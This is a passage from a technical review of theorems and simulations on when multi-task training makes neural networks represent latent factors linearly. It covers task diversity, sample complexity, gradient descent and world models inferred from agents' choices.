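The best prediction for each task is the mean of its target, which is already a weighted sum of the factors. So W z(x) = C x holds at the optimum without any detour through probabilities. Keeping only D independent tasks makes both matrices square and invertible, which gives z(x) = W⁻¹C x. There is no leftover term ν because the network has no spare units. (A second stage adds causal assumptions in order to recover individual factors.)

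Chen and colleagues also assume that the fitting problem has a unique solution. This must mean that the predictions are unique, which is enough for the proof. The network's parameters can't be unique, because the heads can undo any invertible linear change to the representation.

They tested the first stage on simulated data with 20 latent factors and 500 tasks of 200 examples each, using a random neural network as the observation map. They found the linear transformation that best aligned the representation with the true factors, then averaged the correlations between the two. The average ranged from 0.84 to 0.98 across nine settings, which is good but short of the exact recovery that the theorem guarantees at the optimum.

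Nobody knows the true factors for real molecules, so Chen and colleagues trained each network five times and compared the copies. This tests whether the networks agree, as in the theorem of Roeder and colleagues, not whether they recover the true factors. On a data set with 80 properties of superconductors, the average correlation was 0.99 for representations with 5 units, 0.93 with 20 and 0.52 with 80. On QM9, a data set with 12 quantum-chemical properties of small molecules, agreement persisted up to eight units and then dropped sharply.

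Chen and colleagues attribute the drops to redundant tasks. For example, one of the 12 properties in QM9 is the difference between two others, so predicting it adds no new equation. The algebra leads to the same expectation, because units beyond the rank of the task matrix can differ from one copy to the next.

### Ordinary classification

When the labels are classes, the linearity of the log-odds needs another source, which can be the way the classes are distributed. Suppose that ripeness, r, is normally distributed in two orchards, with means of 0.1 and −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in both, and that the task is to tell which orchard a fruit came from. If both orchards are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives log-odds of exactly 5r in favour of the first. A fruit with r = 0.2 has log-odds of 1, or a probability of 0.73 of coming from the first orchard. The log-odds are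 linear because the standard deviations are equal, which makes the r² terms from the two normal densities cancel. If the second orchard had a standard deviation of 0.4, a term of −9.4r² would remain and the log-odds would no longer be linear in r.

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, use a version of this idea on a sphere. They note that Roeder and colleagues had related two learned representations only to each other, and they aim to relate learned representations to the ground truth. In their model, the latent vector x and the centre v_c of each class c have length 1. Within a class, x follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the sphere's counterpart of a round normal distribution, with density proportional to exp(κ v_c·x). The number κ, which is the same for every class, sets how tightly each class clusters around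 its centre.

If all classes are equally common, the log-odds between classes i and j are κ(vᵢ − vⱼ)·x, which is exactly linear in x, so the shared algebra applies. The theorem also requires a continuous, injective observation map, class centres whose differences span the latent space, an encoder with exactly D outputs, and training that reaches the global minimum of the cross-entropy loss. Under these conditions, the representation is an invertible linear function of x.

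Reizinger and colleagues first prove this for an artificial task in which each training example and its altered copies form a separate class. They treat ordinary classification as a special case and conclude that an "(almost) arbitrary classification task" is enough. The "almost" is needed because if the labels had nothing to do with the latent factors, the correct log-odds would be zero everywhere and would reveal nothing about x. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that real classes are often unequal in size and that some factors, such as an object's orientation in three dimensions, don't fit on a sphere of this kind.

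In their simulations, an invertible network turned latent vectors into inputs, and a second network learned to classify the inputs. The table gives the share of variance in the latent vectors that a linear decoder explained on held-out data. The standard setting had 5 latent dimensions, 100 classes and κ = 10.

| Setting | Variance explained |
| --- | --- |
| Standard | 99.8% |
| 10 latent dimensions | 97.2% |
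| 20 latent dimensions | 82.1% |
| 10 classes | 97.5% |
| κ = 50 | 65.5% |
| Normal distributions within classes | 99.6% |
| Laplace distributions within classes | 85.4% |

The first five rows satisfy the theorem's assumptions about the data, so their shortfalls must come from limited data or imperfect training. The drop is largest at κ = 50. Reizinger and colleagues suggest this is because the samples crowd too closely around the class centres. Tighter classes also overlap less, leaving fewer inputs of uncertain class, which are the ones that carry information about distance. Normal distributions with equal spreads also give linear log-odds in ordinary flat space, which makes the success with them less surprising.

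Reizinger and colleagues then used DisLib, a benchmark built from the kind of image data sets that Locatello and colleagues had used. They trained networks to predict only the category of the object in each image, then tried to decode other factors linearly. With a convolutional network, the correlation between true and decoded object size in the Shapes 3D data rose from 0.21 for raw pixels to 0.99. In the MPI 3D photographs of a real robot arm's workspace, the correlation for vertical position rose from 0.44 to 0.71.

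These results support the theorem less than they seem to. One of the data sets, dSprites, contains just three shapes, each of which appears at every position and size. Position therefore gives no information about shape, and an optimal classifier does not need to encode it. Yet position was decodable with a correlation of 0.99. Something other than the task's requirements, perhaps the architecture, must have preserved it. Raw pixels alone gave 0.92, and the DisLib comparison includes no untrained network to show how much the training contributed.

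In the ImageNet-X data set, human annotators have marked how ImageNet photographs differ from typical ones, for example by being unusually dark. Reizinger and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the second-to-last layer of two networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. The classifiers decoded most of the annotated factors significantly better than chance, although brightness and darkness could also be decoded from pixels or from untrained networks. Decoding a yes-or-no annotation better than chance is a much weaker result than recovering a continuous factor up to a linear transformation, and Reizinger and colleagues accept that the annotations are probably not the true latent factors.

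### More units than needed, or fewer

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, don't assume a sphere and allow the representation to have any number of units. They assume that the correct class probabilities are the softmax of Cx. Their result then depends on the rank of C after subtracting its average row from every row, which leaves the softmax unchanged. This rank, which they call the effective dimensionality, can be smaller than D if the labels don't depend on every factor.

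Their first theorem covers representations with at least as many units as the effective dimensionality. Every optimal network then has the form z(x) = Bx + ν(x), where WB = C and Wν(x) = 0. All the factors are linearly decodable if C has rank D, but only some combinations of them are guaranteed to be if its rank is lower. For example, if every task depends only on the sum of ripeness and size, the network has to encode that sum but doesn't have to encode the difference between the two.

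The term ν can affect whether a researcher finds a linear decoder. For example, suppose a network represents ripeness r and size s with three units, z₁ = r + 4s², z₂ = s and z₃ = r − 4s², and its readout uses ½z₁ + ½z₃ for ripeness and z₂ for size. The 4s² terms cancel in the readout, so the network gives the same answers as one that stores r and s directly, and a linear probe on all three units would recover both factors. But a researcher who recorded only the first two units would find no linear decoder for ripeness. The theorem therefore offers no guarantee for partial recordings, which are often all that neuroscientists can get.

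In a wide network, ν may occupy most of the representation. In ResNet-50, the ImageNet classes leave at least 1,049 dimensions of the last hidden layer unconstrained. Measures that weight all activations equally, such as distances between representations, could mostly reflect those dimensions.

The second theorem covers representations with fewer units than the effective dimensionality. No readout can then match all the correct logits, so the first step of the shared algebra no longer holds. A linear decoder for every factor is also impossible, because weighted sums of two activations, for example, cannot recover eight independent quantities. Zhou and Klindt add that, apart from special cases, the optimal representation also distorts the information it keeps, because it is a nonlinear function of the factors.

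The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best encoder were linear, z = Bx, with too few units. Then Bx is zero along some line in latent space, so the network gives every class the same probability all along that line, even though the correct probabilities change. An encoder can adjust its output for one small region of inputs without changing it elsewhere, and at an optimum no such adjustment can help. Along the line, this condition requires a weighted sum of exponentials to equal zero everywhere. Exponentials with different growth rates can do this only if all their weights are zero. The readout weights would then be identical for every class, so the network would output equal probabilities for every input. A linear encoder can easily do better, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the best.

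To test the prediction, Zhou and Klindt set the effective dimensionality to 8 and trained encoders with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units. They compared linear encoders with nonlinear multilayer encoders, using three distributions of latent factors and ten random seeds for each configuration. The score was the KL divergence between the correct and predicted probabilities, which is zero for a perfect match. With 2, 4 or 6 units, the nonlinear encoders did better under all three distributions. With 8 or 10 units, both kinds scored close to zero.

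This confirms that a linear encoder is not optimal below the threshold. It doesn't directly measure how linear the nonlinear encoders became above the threshold, but in a separate experiment with equal numbers of units and factors, Zhou and Klindt found nearly perfect linear recovery in every configuration.

The distortion also depends on the loss function. In regression with squared error, the best representation for a given readout is W⁺Cx, which is linear in x however few units the network has. A narrow regression network would therefore lose some combinations of the factors without distorting the others. Cross-entropy weights errors differently in different parts of the range, so the best representation for a narrow network is nonlinear.

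(Further theorems by Zhou and Klindt add conditions under which individual factors can be recovered.)

### Is noise still needed?

None of these results requires noise in the observations, so they hold even when a network receives a perfect picture of every fruit. The classification results do require the correct answers to be uncertain, but the source of that uncertainty differs between them.

| Result | Why the correct outputs are linear in the factors | Why the outputs carry graded information |
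| --- | --- | --- |
| Vafidis and colleagues | Flat boundaries and Gaussian noise, which make the logits approximately linear | The observations are noisy |
| Roeder and colleagues | No such assumption, because the theorem compares two networks | Both networks output softmax probabilities |
| Chen and colleagues | The targets are weighted sums of the factors | The targets are numbers |
| Reizinger and colleagues | The classes are equally tight clusters on a sphere | The classes overlap |
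| Zhou and Klindt | The theorem assumes it outright | The labels are random, with softmax probabilities |

Regression does not require uncertainty. If a fruit's price is an exact weighted sum of its ripeness and size, a network that predicts the price perfectly has the distance information it needs, and the algebra is the same when the noise variance is zero.

For classification, the form of the uncertainty matters as well as its presence. Suppose a person sorting fruit into "buy" and "don't buy" gives each fruit a score c·x, adds a random error and compares the result with a threshold. Logistic errors make the correct logit exactly linear in x, as Zhou and Klindt assume, while Gaussian errors make it nonlinear, as does Gaussian noise in the observations. The exact linearity therefore comes from choosing an error distribution that matches the readout.

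None of the classification theorems applies if the sorter makes no errors and the inputs are clean, for the same reason that the trilateration argument fails without noise. So these theorems don't explain Johnston and Fusi's noise-free results either.

### World models recovered from behaviour

According to a different kind of theorem, an agent that is competent at many tasks must have learned how its environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other. An action a in state s leads to state s′ with some fixed probability, and these transition probabilities make up the world model. The agent sees the current state, receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness.

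A goal's depth, n, is the number of steps it has. Richens and colleagues assume that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They show how to estimate the transition probabilities just by giving the agent goals and watching what it does.

For example, suppose that pressing a button opens a hatch with an unknown probability p. An experimenter has the agent press the button 20 times and lets it choose between two goals, either that the hatch opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. The agent commits to a goal with its first action. It can't influence the hatch, so it should choose the more likely outcome. If p is 0.35, "more than k" is the better choice up to k = 6, where it has a 58% chance, and "at most k" is better from k = 7, where it has a 60% chance. An experimenter who sees the agent switch to "at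 most k" at k = 7 can infer that p is about 0.35.

With goals of depth n, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.35, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.071. It shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals. But Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach in a single step, its choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

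Each choice is a yes-or-no answer, as in the noise-free fruit tasks. The procedure finds a number by varying the threshold k, much as many closely spaced task boundaries would locate a fruit to within a small cell. At any finite depth, the result always has some error.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This happened even though every agent violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals.

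*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to environments the agent can't fully observe. It also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough. Each goal in this set offers only two sequences of steps, and for agents that don't act at random, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

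Oddly, as Cifuentes points out, the extension to hidden states implies that an agent's choices must reveal the transition probabilities even if all states look identical to it. This is because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. After the first choice, the agent can move at random and still do as well as possible, perhaps reaching the goal without knowing it. But the first choice requires knowing which outcome is likelier. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it could be optimal without knowing the hidden environment. The result therefore depends largely on how the goals are phrased, just as the classification theorems rely on labels that depend on the latent factors.

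These results are sometimes worded much like the claim about linear representations, but they don't restrict how an agent encodes information internally. Richens and colleagues recover the model from the agent's policy (its choices given each goal and history), not from its activations. They add that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The hidden layers could be reversibly scrambled without changing the agent's choices, and the same model would still be recoverable, as with an unrestricted readout.

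The theorems also recover different kinds of quantity. Ripeness varies from one fruit to the next, and a linear probe can track it in the activations. The probability that a button opens a hatch is fixed, so an agent may store it in its weights, with no activation that varies with it, and reveal it only through its choices across many goals.

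## How many tasks are needed, and how diverse must they be?

The theorems on linear decodability require the task matrix C to have rank D, which takes at least D tasks. For an optimal network, an additional task matters only if its weight vector is not a linear combination of the existing ones. Suppose fruit varies in ripeness and size, and 100 shops each decide whether to stock a fruit based only on its ripeness. All 100 rows of C are (1, 0), so C has rank 1, and an optimal network doesn't need to encode size. The rank stays at 1 even if the shops set different thresholds for ripeness. Adding one task that depends on size raises it to 2. For this reason, Chen and colleagues count only linearly independent weight vectors in their "effective number of tasks."

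Training must also require the network to answer all the tasks for each input. Vafidis and colleagues trained a recurrent network on two tasks with perpendicular boundaries, x₁ = x₂ and x₁ = −x₂, which together span the latent space. A cue indicated the current task, and the network answered only that one. It developed a separate set of stable states for each task, one apparently tracking the difference between the two factors and the other their sum. No state represented both quantities, so a decoder could not recover the two factors. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the network outputs all N probabilities for every input.

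### Nearly parallel tasks

Rank D is enough if the network's outputs are exactly right, but if they are slightly wrong, the tasks also need to differ substantially. Suppose one task depends on ripeness alone, with weight vector (1, 0), and the other has a weight vector 5 degrees away, about (0.996, 0.087). C has rank 2, so exact outputs still determine both factors.

The singular values of C show what happens to inexact outputs. Each one gives the combined response of the tasks when the latent factors move one unit in a particular direction. For two weight vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, they are

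√(1 + cos θ) and √(1 − cos θ).

At 5 degrees, these are 1.413 for the direction midway between the two weight vectors (almost pure ripeness) and 0.0617 for the perpendicular direction (almost pure size).

The least-squares formula for μ divides by these numbers. If both distances are off by the same amount in the same direction, the formula shrinks the error vector to 0.71 times its length. If they are off in opposite directions, it amplifies the error about 16-fold and puts nearly all of it into the estimate of size.

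| Angle between the tasks | Smallest singular value | Largest amplification of errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90° | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.541 | 1.8 |
| 20° | 0.246 | 4.1 |
| 5° | 0.0617 | 16.2 |
| 1° | 0.0123 | 81 |

Suppose both boundaries pass through the origin. For the crate with μ = (0.05, −0.03) and a standard error of 0.0447, the correct probability for the second task is 0.854. If the network outputs 0.864 instead, the formula's estimate of size changes from −0.030 to −0.007. This error adds only about 0.0004 to that task's cross-entropy loss of 0.415, so training puts very little pressure on the network to correct it.

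Random tasks can be nearly parallel by chance. With two factors, two random boundaries have a 1 in 18 chance of lying within 5 degrees of parallel. With more factors, random matrix theory roughly predicts that the smallest singular value is usually close to zero when there are as many random tasks as factors, and close to 1 when there are four times as many, so that no direction amplifies errors much.

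### Averaging errors over many tasks

Extra tasks can also average out errors. In a corollary, Vafidis and colleagues consider a classifier whose output for each task is the correct probability plus an error. If these errors have zero mean and equal variance and are independent across tasks, and if C is well conditioned (its singular values are of similar size), the error in the estimate of μ should fall roughly as 1/√N.

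The least-squares formula gives the estimate of each factor a standard error of s√(D/N) if the weight vectors of the N tasks cover the D directions evenly and each distance has an independent error with standard deviation s. With two factors and 24 tasks, that is 0.29s. Poor coverage can cancel the benefit of having many tasks. The two tasks 5 degrees apart would each need 263 copies, with an independent error in every copy, to locate μ along the weak direction as accurately as two tasks at right angles would.

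The most doubtful assumption is that the outputs' errors are independent, because one network produces all the outputs from one representation. If its hidden layer overestimates ripeness, every output that depends on ripeness shifts as it would for a riper crate. The least-squares formula then gives the same estimate as it would for a riper crate, and adding tasks doesn't help.

The assumption of zero-mean errors also guarantees less than it seems to, because it applies to probabilities and the formula uses distances. Suppose the correct probability is 0.987 and the network is equally likely to output 0.977 or 0.997. Its output is right on average, but the distances calculated from those two outputs average 0.106 instead of the correct 0.100, because Φ⁻¹ curves sharply upward near 1. Adding tasks reduces the scatter but generally not this bias, so the 1/√N rate is closer to a best case than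 to a prediction for trained networks.

### Learning from limited data

Other theoretical work concerns how many examples are needed to learn the shared representation. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, consider N training tasks with n examples each. Every task applies its own function to a shared representation of the input. The learner chooses the representation and task functions that best fit the training data, freezes the representation, and then learns a new task from m further examples.

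Their measure of diversity compares two costs of using a candidate representation in place of the true one. The first is the average increase in loss on the training tasks, after fitting the best available function for each task. The second is the increase in loss on the least favourable new task. The training tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if every candidate satisfies

increase on the worst new task ≤ (average increase on the training tasks)/ν + ε.

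For example, with ν = 0.1 and ε = 0, a representation that adds 0.01 to the loss on the training tasks adds at most 0.1 on any new task. If ν is close to zero, good training performance guarantees very little about new tasks.

When the task functions are linear, ν is at least a constant multiple of the smallest eigenvalue of CᵀC/N, which equals C's smallest singular value squared, divided by N. This eigenvalue is 0.5 for two tasks at right angles, 0.0019 for two tasks 5 degrees apart, and zero for the 100 identical shops.

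The bound on the excess loss for the new task has roughly the form

(1/ν) √((K_h + N K_f)/(nN)) + √(K_f/m),

where K_h and K_f measure the complexity of the representation and of a single task function. K_h is usually much larger, but all nN training examples contribute to reducing its effect. Tripuraneni and colleagues contrast this with an earlier general bound that improved only with the number of tasks, however many examples each task had. The new task needs only enough examples to learn a simple function. In their logistic regression example, that number grows with D instead of the much larger number of input dimensions.

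For regression with linear readouts, this amounts to a finite-data version of linear identifiability. One possible new task is to predict ripeness. The extra squared error on that task equals the error of the best linear decoder for ripeness, so if the loss can't increase much on any new task, every factor is nearly linearly decodable. Tripuraneni and colleagues apply the bound to deep networks, so the true representation can be a nonlinear function of the input. But they assume that some network in the class computes this representation exactly, that all tasks share the same input distribution, and that the learner finds the best fit.

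Language models often train on a single task with a very large number of classes. Zhao, Chen and Du (2023), in *Blessing of Class Diversity in Pre-training*, prove that classes can then take the place of tasks. In masked language modelling, a network predicts a missing word from a vocabulary of about 30,000 items, using a representation that typically has 768 to 2,048 dimensions. Each item has its own row in the readout matrix W, so W has more than enough rows to span the representation. The diversity parameter is the smallest eigenvalue of WᵀW for the optimal readout, and it again appears in the denominator of the bound.

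A large vocabulary doesn't guarantee diversity, since 30,000 rows could still lie close to a smaller subspace. Like Zhou and Klindt, Zhao and colleagues assume that the labels follow a softmax of linear logits. Their proof also contains a factor of e^(−10q), where q is the norm of the vector of logits. For a model to give one word in 30,000 a probability of one half, q must be about 10, which makes the factor smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰. The theorem gives a sensible definition of diversity for classes, but with a factor this small it can't provide a realistic estimate of how much text a model needs.

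These are upper bounds, which leaves open whether low diversity really does that much damage. Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026), in *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, answer this for a simpler setting, in which the latent factors are weighted sums of d raw inputs. The learner has to find the D-dimensional subspace of the inputs that matters. For linear regression and binary classification, under certain conditions on the data, they prove upper and lower bounds that match up to constant factors. If λ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of CᵀC/N, the best achievable worst-case error is of order

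√(d/(λnN)) + √(d/(λ²n²N)),

where the error is the sine of the largest angle between the true and estimated subspaces. The first term dominates when nλ is well above 1, and the second when it is well below.

With enough data, the error grows as 1/√λ. Tasks 5 degrees apart have a λ 263 times smaller than tasks at right angles, so the error is 16 times larger, as in the calculation with singular values. Compensating for this would take 263 times as much data. Under the bound of Tripuraneni and colleagues, where ν is outside the square root, it would take about 69,000 times as much.

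Cai and colleagues also analyse a case much like the 100 shops, in which N − 1 tasks are identical and one depends on a different direction. Here λ is 1/N, so N cancels from the first term and leaves √(d/n). Ignoring constants, with 100 input dimensions and 10,000 examples per task, the error is about 0.1 whether there are 2 tasks or 100, because the extra copies carry no information about the rare direction. Splitting the 100 tasks evenly between the two directions would reduce the error to about 0.014.

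The method of combining tasks matters too. Cai and colleagues describe a regression problem in which a standard way of pooling ordinary least-squares estimates fails to converge to the right subspace, however many tasks there are, because the estimation errors share a pattern that averaging doesn't remove. Rescaling the estimates before pooling them fixes the problem.

### Does gradient descent find the shared factors?

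These bounds apply to learners that find the best fit or use a purpose-built estimator, but neural networks train by gradient descent. According to *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning with Shared Linear Representation* (2026), whether multi-task representation learning is solvable remains largely open, even when the representation is linear. Learning the representation and the readouts together is difficult because they multiply each other, which makes it a matrix factorisation problem.

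*Provable Multi-Task Representation Learning by Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Collins, Hassani and colleagues, 2023) contains the first proof for a nonlinear network trained on several tasks. Each input is a vector of d independent normal variables, and the labels depend only on D directions in the input space. Each latent factor is the sign of the input along one of those directions. A task assigns yes or no to each of the 2^D combinations of signs. For instance, a parity task assigns yes when an odd number of the factors in a chosen subset are negative. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, and a separate readout for each task.

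The diversity condition is that any two different combinations of signs have the same label in half of all tasks. Parity tasks chosen uniformly at random satisfy it.

The analysis covers one gradient step on the readouts, followed by one on the hidden weights. After the first step, each readout is proportional to the average hidden activations, weighted by the task's labels. With these readouts, the loss is lower when inputs that have the same label on most tasks have similar activations. Two inputs with the same signs have the same label on every task, but if their signs differ, they have the same label on only half the tasks, and the pair's contributions from the two halves cancel.

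Only pairs with matching signs therefore affect the second step. These pairs match along the D relevant directions and vary at random along the others, so the gradient is about twice as strong for the relevant part of each hidden unit's weights as for the irrelevant part. The right amount of weight decay, which shrinks both parts equally, then removes the irrelevant part almost completely.

The guarantee requires the number of tasks to be much larger than 4^D d. With three factors (D = 3) and 32 input dimensions (d = 32), 4^D d is 2,048, yet 16 tasks worked well in simulations of that size. The bound grows exponentially with D because two random inputs have matching signs with probability only 2^(−D). This proof requires that growth, but gradient descent may not.

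Collins and colleagues also show why one task may not be enough. With three factors, a random parity task leaves out at least one with probability 7/8, and then no algorithm is guaranteed to recover the missing factor, even with unlimited data. The parity of all three depends on every factor, but it is a hard task. Collins and colleagues cite results that gradient-based methods need on the order of d^D examples to learn it. Their multi-task guarantee requires on the order of d² examples in total when the number of factors is fixed.

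They compared the two approaches by training networks for 800 steps with D = 3 and d = 32. The table gives the hidden weights' strongest response to an irrelevant direction divided by their weakest response to a relevant one. This ratio was 2.89 at the start of training, and would ideally be zero.

| Examples per task in each batch | Parity of all three factors | 16 random parity tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
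| 8 | 2.86 | 0.27 |
| 64 | 2.84 | 0.08 |
| 512 | 2.83 | 0.03 |

The amount of data can't explain the difference, because training on 16 tasks with 8 examples each, or 128 examples per batch, worked far better than training on a single task with 512. Part of the advantage may come from including easy tasks. On average, six of 16 random parity tasks depend on just one factor, which makes them much easier to learn than a three-way parity. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) similarly reports a task that networks could learn only alongside another one, and leaves open why multi-task training makes representations more linear.

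In two other simulations, Collins and colleagues changed the diversity of the tasks without changing their number. In one, they trained networks on 32 parity tasks with four factors. When one factor had a sampling weight of 0.1 and the others 0.3, the hidden weights captured the relevant subspace much less well than with equal weights. In the other, they simulated an unlimited supply of tasks. When inputs with different signs had the same label in 55% of tasks, the error fell from 2.29 to 0.08 in 800 steps, but it fell only to 0.25 when they had the same label in 75% of tasks.

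Separate readouts were also essential. Networks with one readout for all tasks didn't recover the relevant directions. This fits the proof, in which the useful objective arises only after each readout has adapted to its own task.

The result is limited evidence about linear decodability, because the relevant quantities are weighted sums of the inputs and a linear decoder could recover them before any training. Collins and colleagues prove that the network learns to ignore irrelevant directions, but they don't prove that gradient descent can undo a nonlinear observation map, such as the one from ripeness to pixels.

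Task diversity can also affect training speed. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses a simplified one-layer transformer that infers each regression task from examples in its input. The model converges faster when the tasks come from two overlapping subspaces than when they come from the whole space those subspaces span. The tasks span the same directions in both cases, so rank alone doesn't explain the speedup.

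### Factors that no task uses

No list of tasks could cover every way that fruit varies, but the theorems don't require one to, because D is relative to the tasks. If no task depends on stem colour, for example, its column in C is zero, and an optimal network doesn't have to encode it. Tripuraneni and colleagues point out that if no training task uses some component of the true representation, the training data can't distinguish it from a spurious one. Vafidis and colleagues likewise expect networks to disentangle only the dimensions that the tasks span.

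A new task that depends on stem colour would raise D by one. A network trained on the old tasks could do well on them without encoding stem colour, though it might encode it by accident, much as shape classifiers retained object position in the dSprites images.

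## Do trained networks develop the predicted representations?

The theorems mostly describe networks whose answers are as good as possible. Training never quite reaches that optimum, and it could stop at a network that answers well but stores the latent factors in a form that is not linearly decodable. Johnston and Fusi ran one of the two main sets of simulations that test this, and Vafidis and colleagues ran the other. Both groups generated the inputs and labels from known factors, so they could measure how well a linear decoder recovered those factors.

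### Random tasks in a feedforward network

Johnston and Fusi started from five normally distributed latent factors and used an autoencoder, a network that re-encodes its input and then reconstructs it, to make the tangled code described earlier. They trained the autoencoder to spread its activity over as many dimensions as possible without losing the factors. A second network received the code's 500 numbers, passed them through hidden layers that narrowed from 250 units to 50, and gave a yes-or-no answer for each of N tasks. Each task split the latent space with a flat boundary in a random direction, and there was no noise.

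Points in a high-dimensional space are easy to separate, so a linear classifier could already perform such tasks accurately on the tangled code. The network could therefore have done well by passing the code along more or less unchanged. Networks whose layers were all as wide as the input also developed abstract representations, so the narrow layers did not force the simplification.

With one task, the activity in the last hidden layer collapsed onto a line, with one answer clustered at each end. With two tasks, it spread over a plane that represented two mixtures of the factors. By ten tasks, the clusters had largely merged into a continuous range, although the labels were still only yes or no.

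Johnston and Fusi trained ten networks for each number of tasks and gave them both versions of the held-out-region test. In the classifier version, where chance is 50%, accuracy passed 90% with 8 tasks. In the regression version, r² (the share of a factor's variance that the decoder explains) passed 0.8 with 9 tasks.

Five tasks are enough in the theorems, but real networks needed a few more. This is unsurprising because five random boundaries usually leave some direction poorly covered. These networks also had no noise, so the trilateration theorem doesn't guarantee success for them, however many tasks they are trained on.

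Johnston and Fusi take the high regression scores as a sign that the network preserved magnitudes, but a score a little above 0.8 doesn't establish that. In the basic version of the experiment, every boundary passes through the centre of the latent space, so doubling all five factors never changes a label. A network could therefore keep the direction of x and discard its length. With five normally distributed factors, a linear decoder would still reach an r² of about 0.9 on such a code. Johnston and Fusi also tried boundaries at random distances from the centre, for which length does matter, and the results hardly changed.

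The representation was also useful for new tasks. After the network was trained on ten tasks, a linear classifier on its last hidden layer could learn an eleventh from a few examples almost as well as a classifier given the latent factors.

### Why the labels favour a simple code

Johnston and Fusi explain their result with a simplified network that has a linear readout and a squared-error loss. For an input with latent factors x, the loss is

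½ ‖sign(Cx) − W z(x)‖²,

where sign(Cx) is the list of correct answers, written as +1 for yes and −1 for no. If a gradient step could change the activations directly, it would add a multiple of Wᵀ(sign(Cx) − W z(x)) to z(x). Training therefore pulls the representation towards a linear transformation of the labels.

The labels have fewer dimensions than one might expect. If all the weight vectors have length 1, the covariance between the labels of tasks i and j is

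1 − (2/π) arccos(cᵢ·cⱼ) ≈ (2/π) cᵢ·cⱼ.

The approximation is good when the two weight vectors are close to perpendicular, as random vectors tend to be in many dimensions. The dot products cᵢ·cⱼ make up the matrix CCᵀ, whose rank is min(N, D). So 50 tasks on five factors produce labels that vary mostly along five dimensions, and training strengthens a five-dimensional part of the hidden activity, or a three-dimensional part if there are only three tasks.

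Some of the variance in the labels falls outside the main dimensions because the approximation fails for the covariance of a task with itself. This covariance is 1, but the formula gives 2/π, or about 0.64. Adding the missing 0.36 increases the variance along all N directions. With ten random tasks and five factors, the five main dimensions would hold roughly 82% of the variance in the labels, and the other five would share the rest.

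By this argument, the latent factors should dominate the representation, with some nonlinear distortion. The argument is only a heuristic for the actual networks, which had sigmoid outputs. It also works less well for small D, where random weight vectors are often far from perpendicular, and Johnston and Fusi did find less abstract representations with fewer factors.

### Missing labels and harder tasks

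The first simulation variants changed how much information the labels contained. The table shows how many tasks the networks needed to pass each threshold, again with five latent factors.

| Labels | Tasks for 90% correct | Tasks for r² of 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every task labels every example | 8 | 9 |
| Same, with boundaries off centre | 9 | 9 |
| Each task labels only half of the latent space | 14 | 14 |
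| Each example has a label for only one task | 11 | 14 |

In the third row, each task covers only part of the latent space, just as people learn how food tastes only for things they can eat. The network therefore has to learn the factors from tasks with different coverage. In the last row, the network produces an answer for every task on every example, but the loss is computed on only one answer, chosen at random, and the input doesn't indicate which.

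Much harder tasks did prevent the networks from learning abstract representations. Johnston and Fusi divided the range of each factor into two or three equally likely intervals, which gives 32 or 243 cells with five factors, and assigned yes or no to each cell at random. Knowing the answer to one grid task barely helps predict the answer to another, so the labels of N tasks vary along roughly N dimensions instead of D. The networks didn't recover the factors in a strongly abstract form, and did worse with the finer grid. This result is consistent with the theorems, which assume flat boundaries, and confirms that having many tasks doesn't help unless the tasks share a common structure.

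A few tasks with flat boundaries can provide that structure. When the networks learned 15 such tasks alongside grid tasks, their representations remained strongly abstract even with more than 45 grid tasks. All the flat-boundary tasks share one code, while each grid task needs its own small nonlinear addition. An animal or a network could therefore learn many arbitrary facts about its inputs without losing a linear code for the main factors.

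Johnston and Fusi also tested boundaries with gentle or sharp curves, which fall between flat boundaries and random grids. They sampled smooth random functions of the factors and labelled an input "yes" wherever the function was positive. With 15 such tasks, the classifier score was above chance at every degree of curvature they tried. The regression score was above chance at many of them, but less consistently.

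Johnston and Fusi also used the same kind of random function to build new inputs. When the functions varied very rapidly, the regression score stayed at chance, although the classifier score was still high. An optimal network could undo any injective observation map, so this failure comes from training. Even linear decoders fitted on the whole latent space did poorly on these inputs, but not on the original tangled code. They suggest that a network may need to expand its inputs into a high-dimensional form that a linear classifier can separate before compressing them.

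The experiments also used more realistic inputs, with one data set of simple white shapes and another of chairs seen from different angles. The tasks were based on continuous factors such as position, size and rotation. An image classifier trained on ImageNet first turned each picture into a list of features. Neither the pixels nor these features passed the held-out-region test, but after multi-task training, scores on this test were strong for classification and moderately high for regression. The layout carried over fully to shapes that the network hadn't seen during multi-task training, and partly to unseen chairs.

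Networks trained by reinforcement learning, which received rewards and punishments instead of correct answers, also developed abstract representations with about ten tasks, but they learned the tasks less reliably.

### Noisy evidence over time

Vafidis and colleagues set up their simulations to match the assumptions of their theorem. In each trial, they drew two latent factors between −½ and ½ and made 20 noisy observations of them, with σ = 0.2. A fixed random network turned each observation into 40 numbers. A recurrent network with 64 hidden units received these numbers one observation at a time, carrying its activity over from each step to the next, and produced its outputs for all the tasks at the end of the trial.

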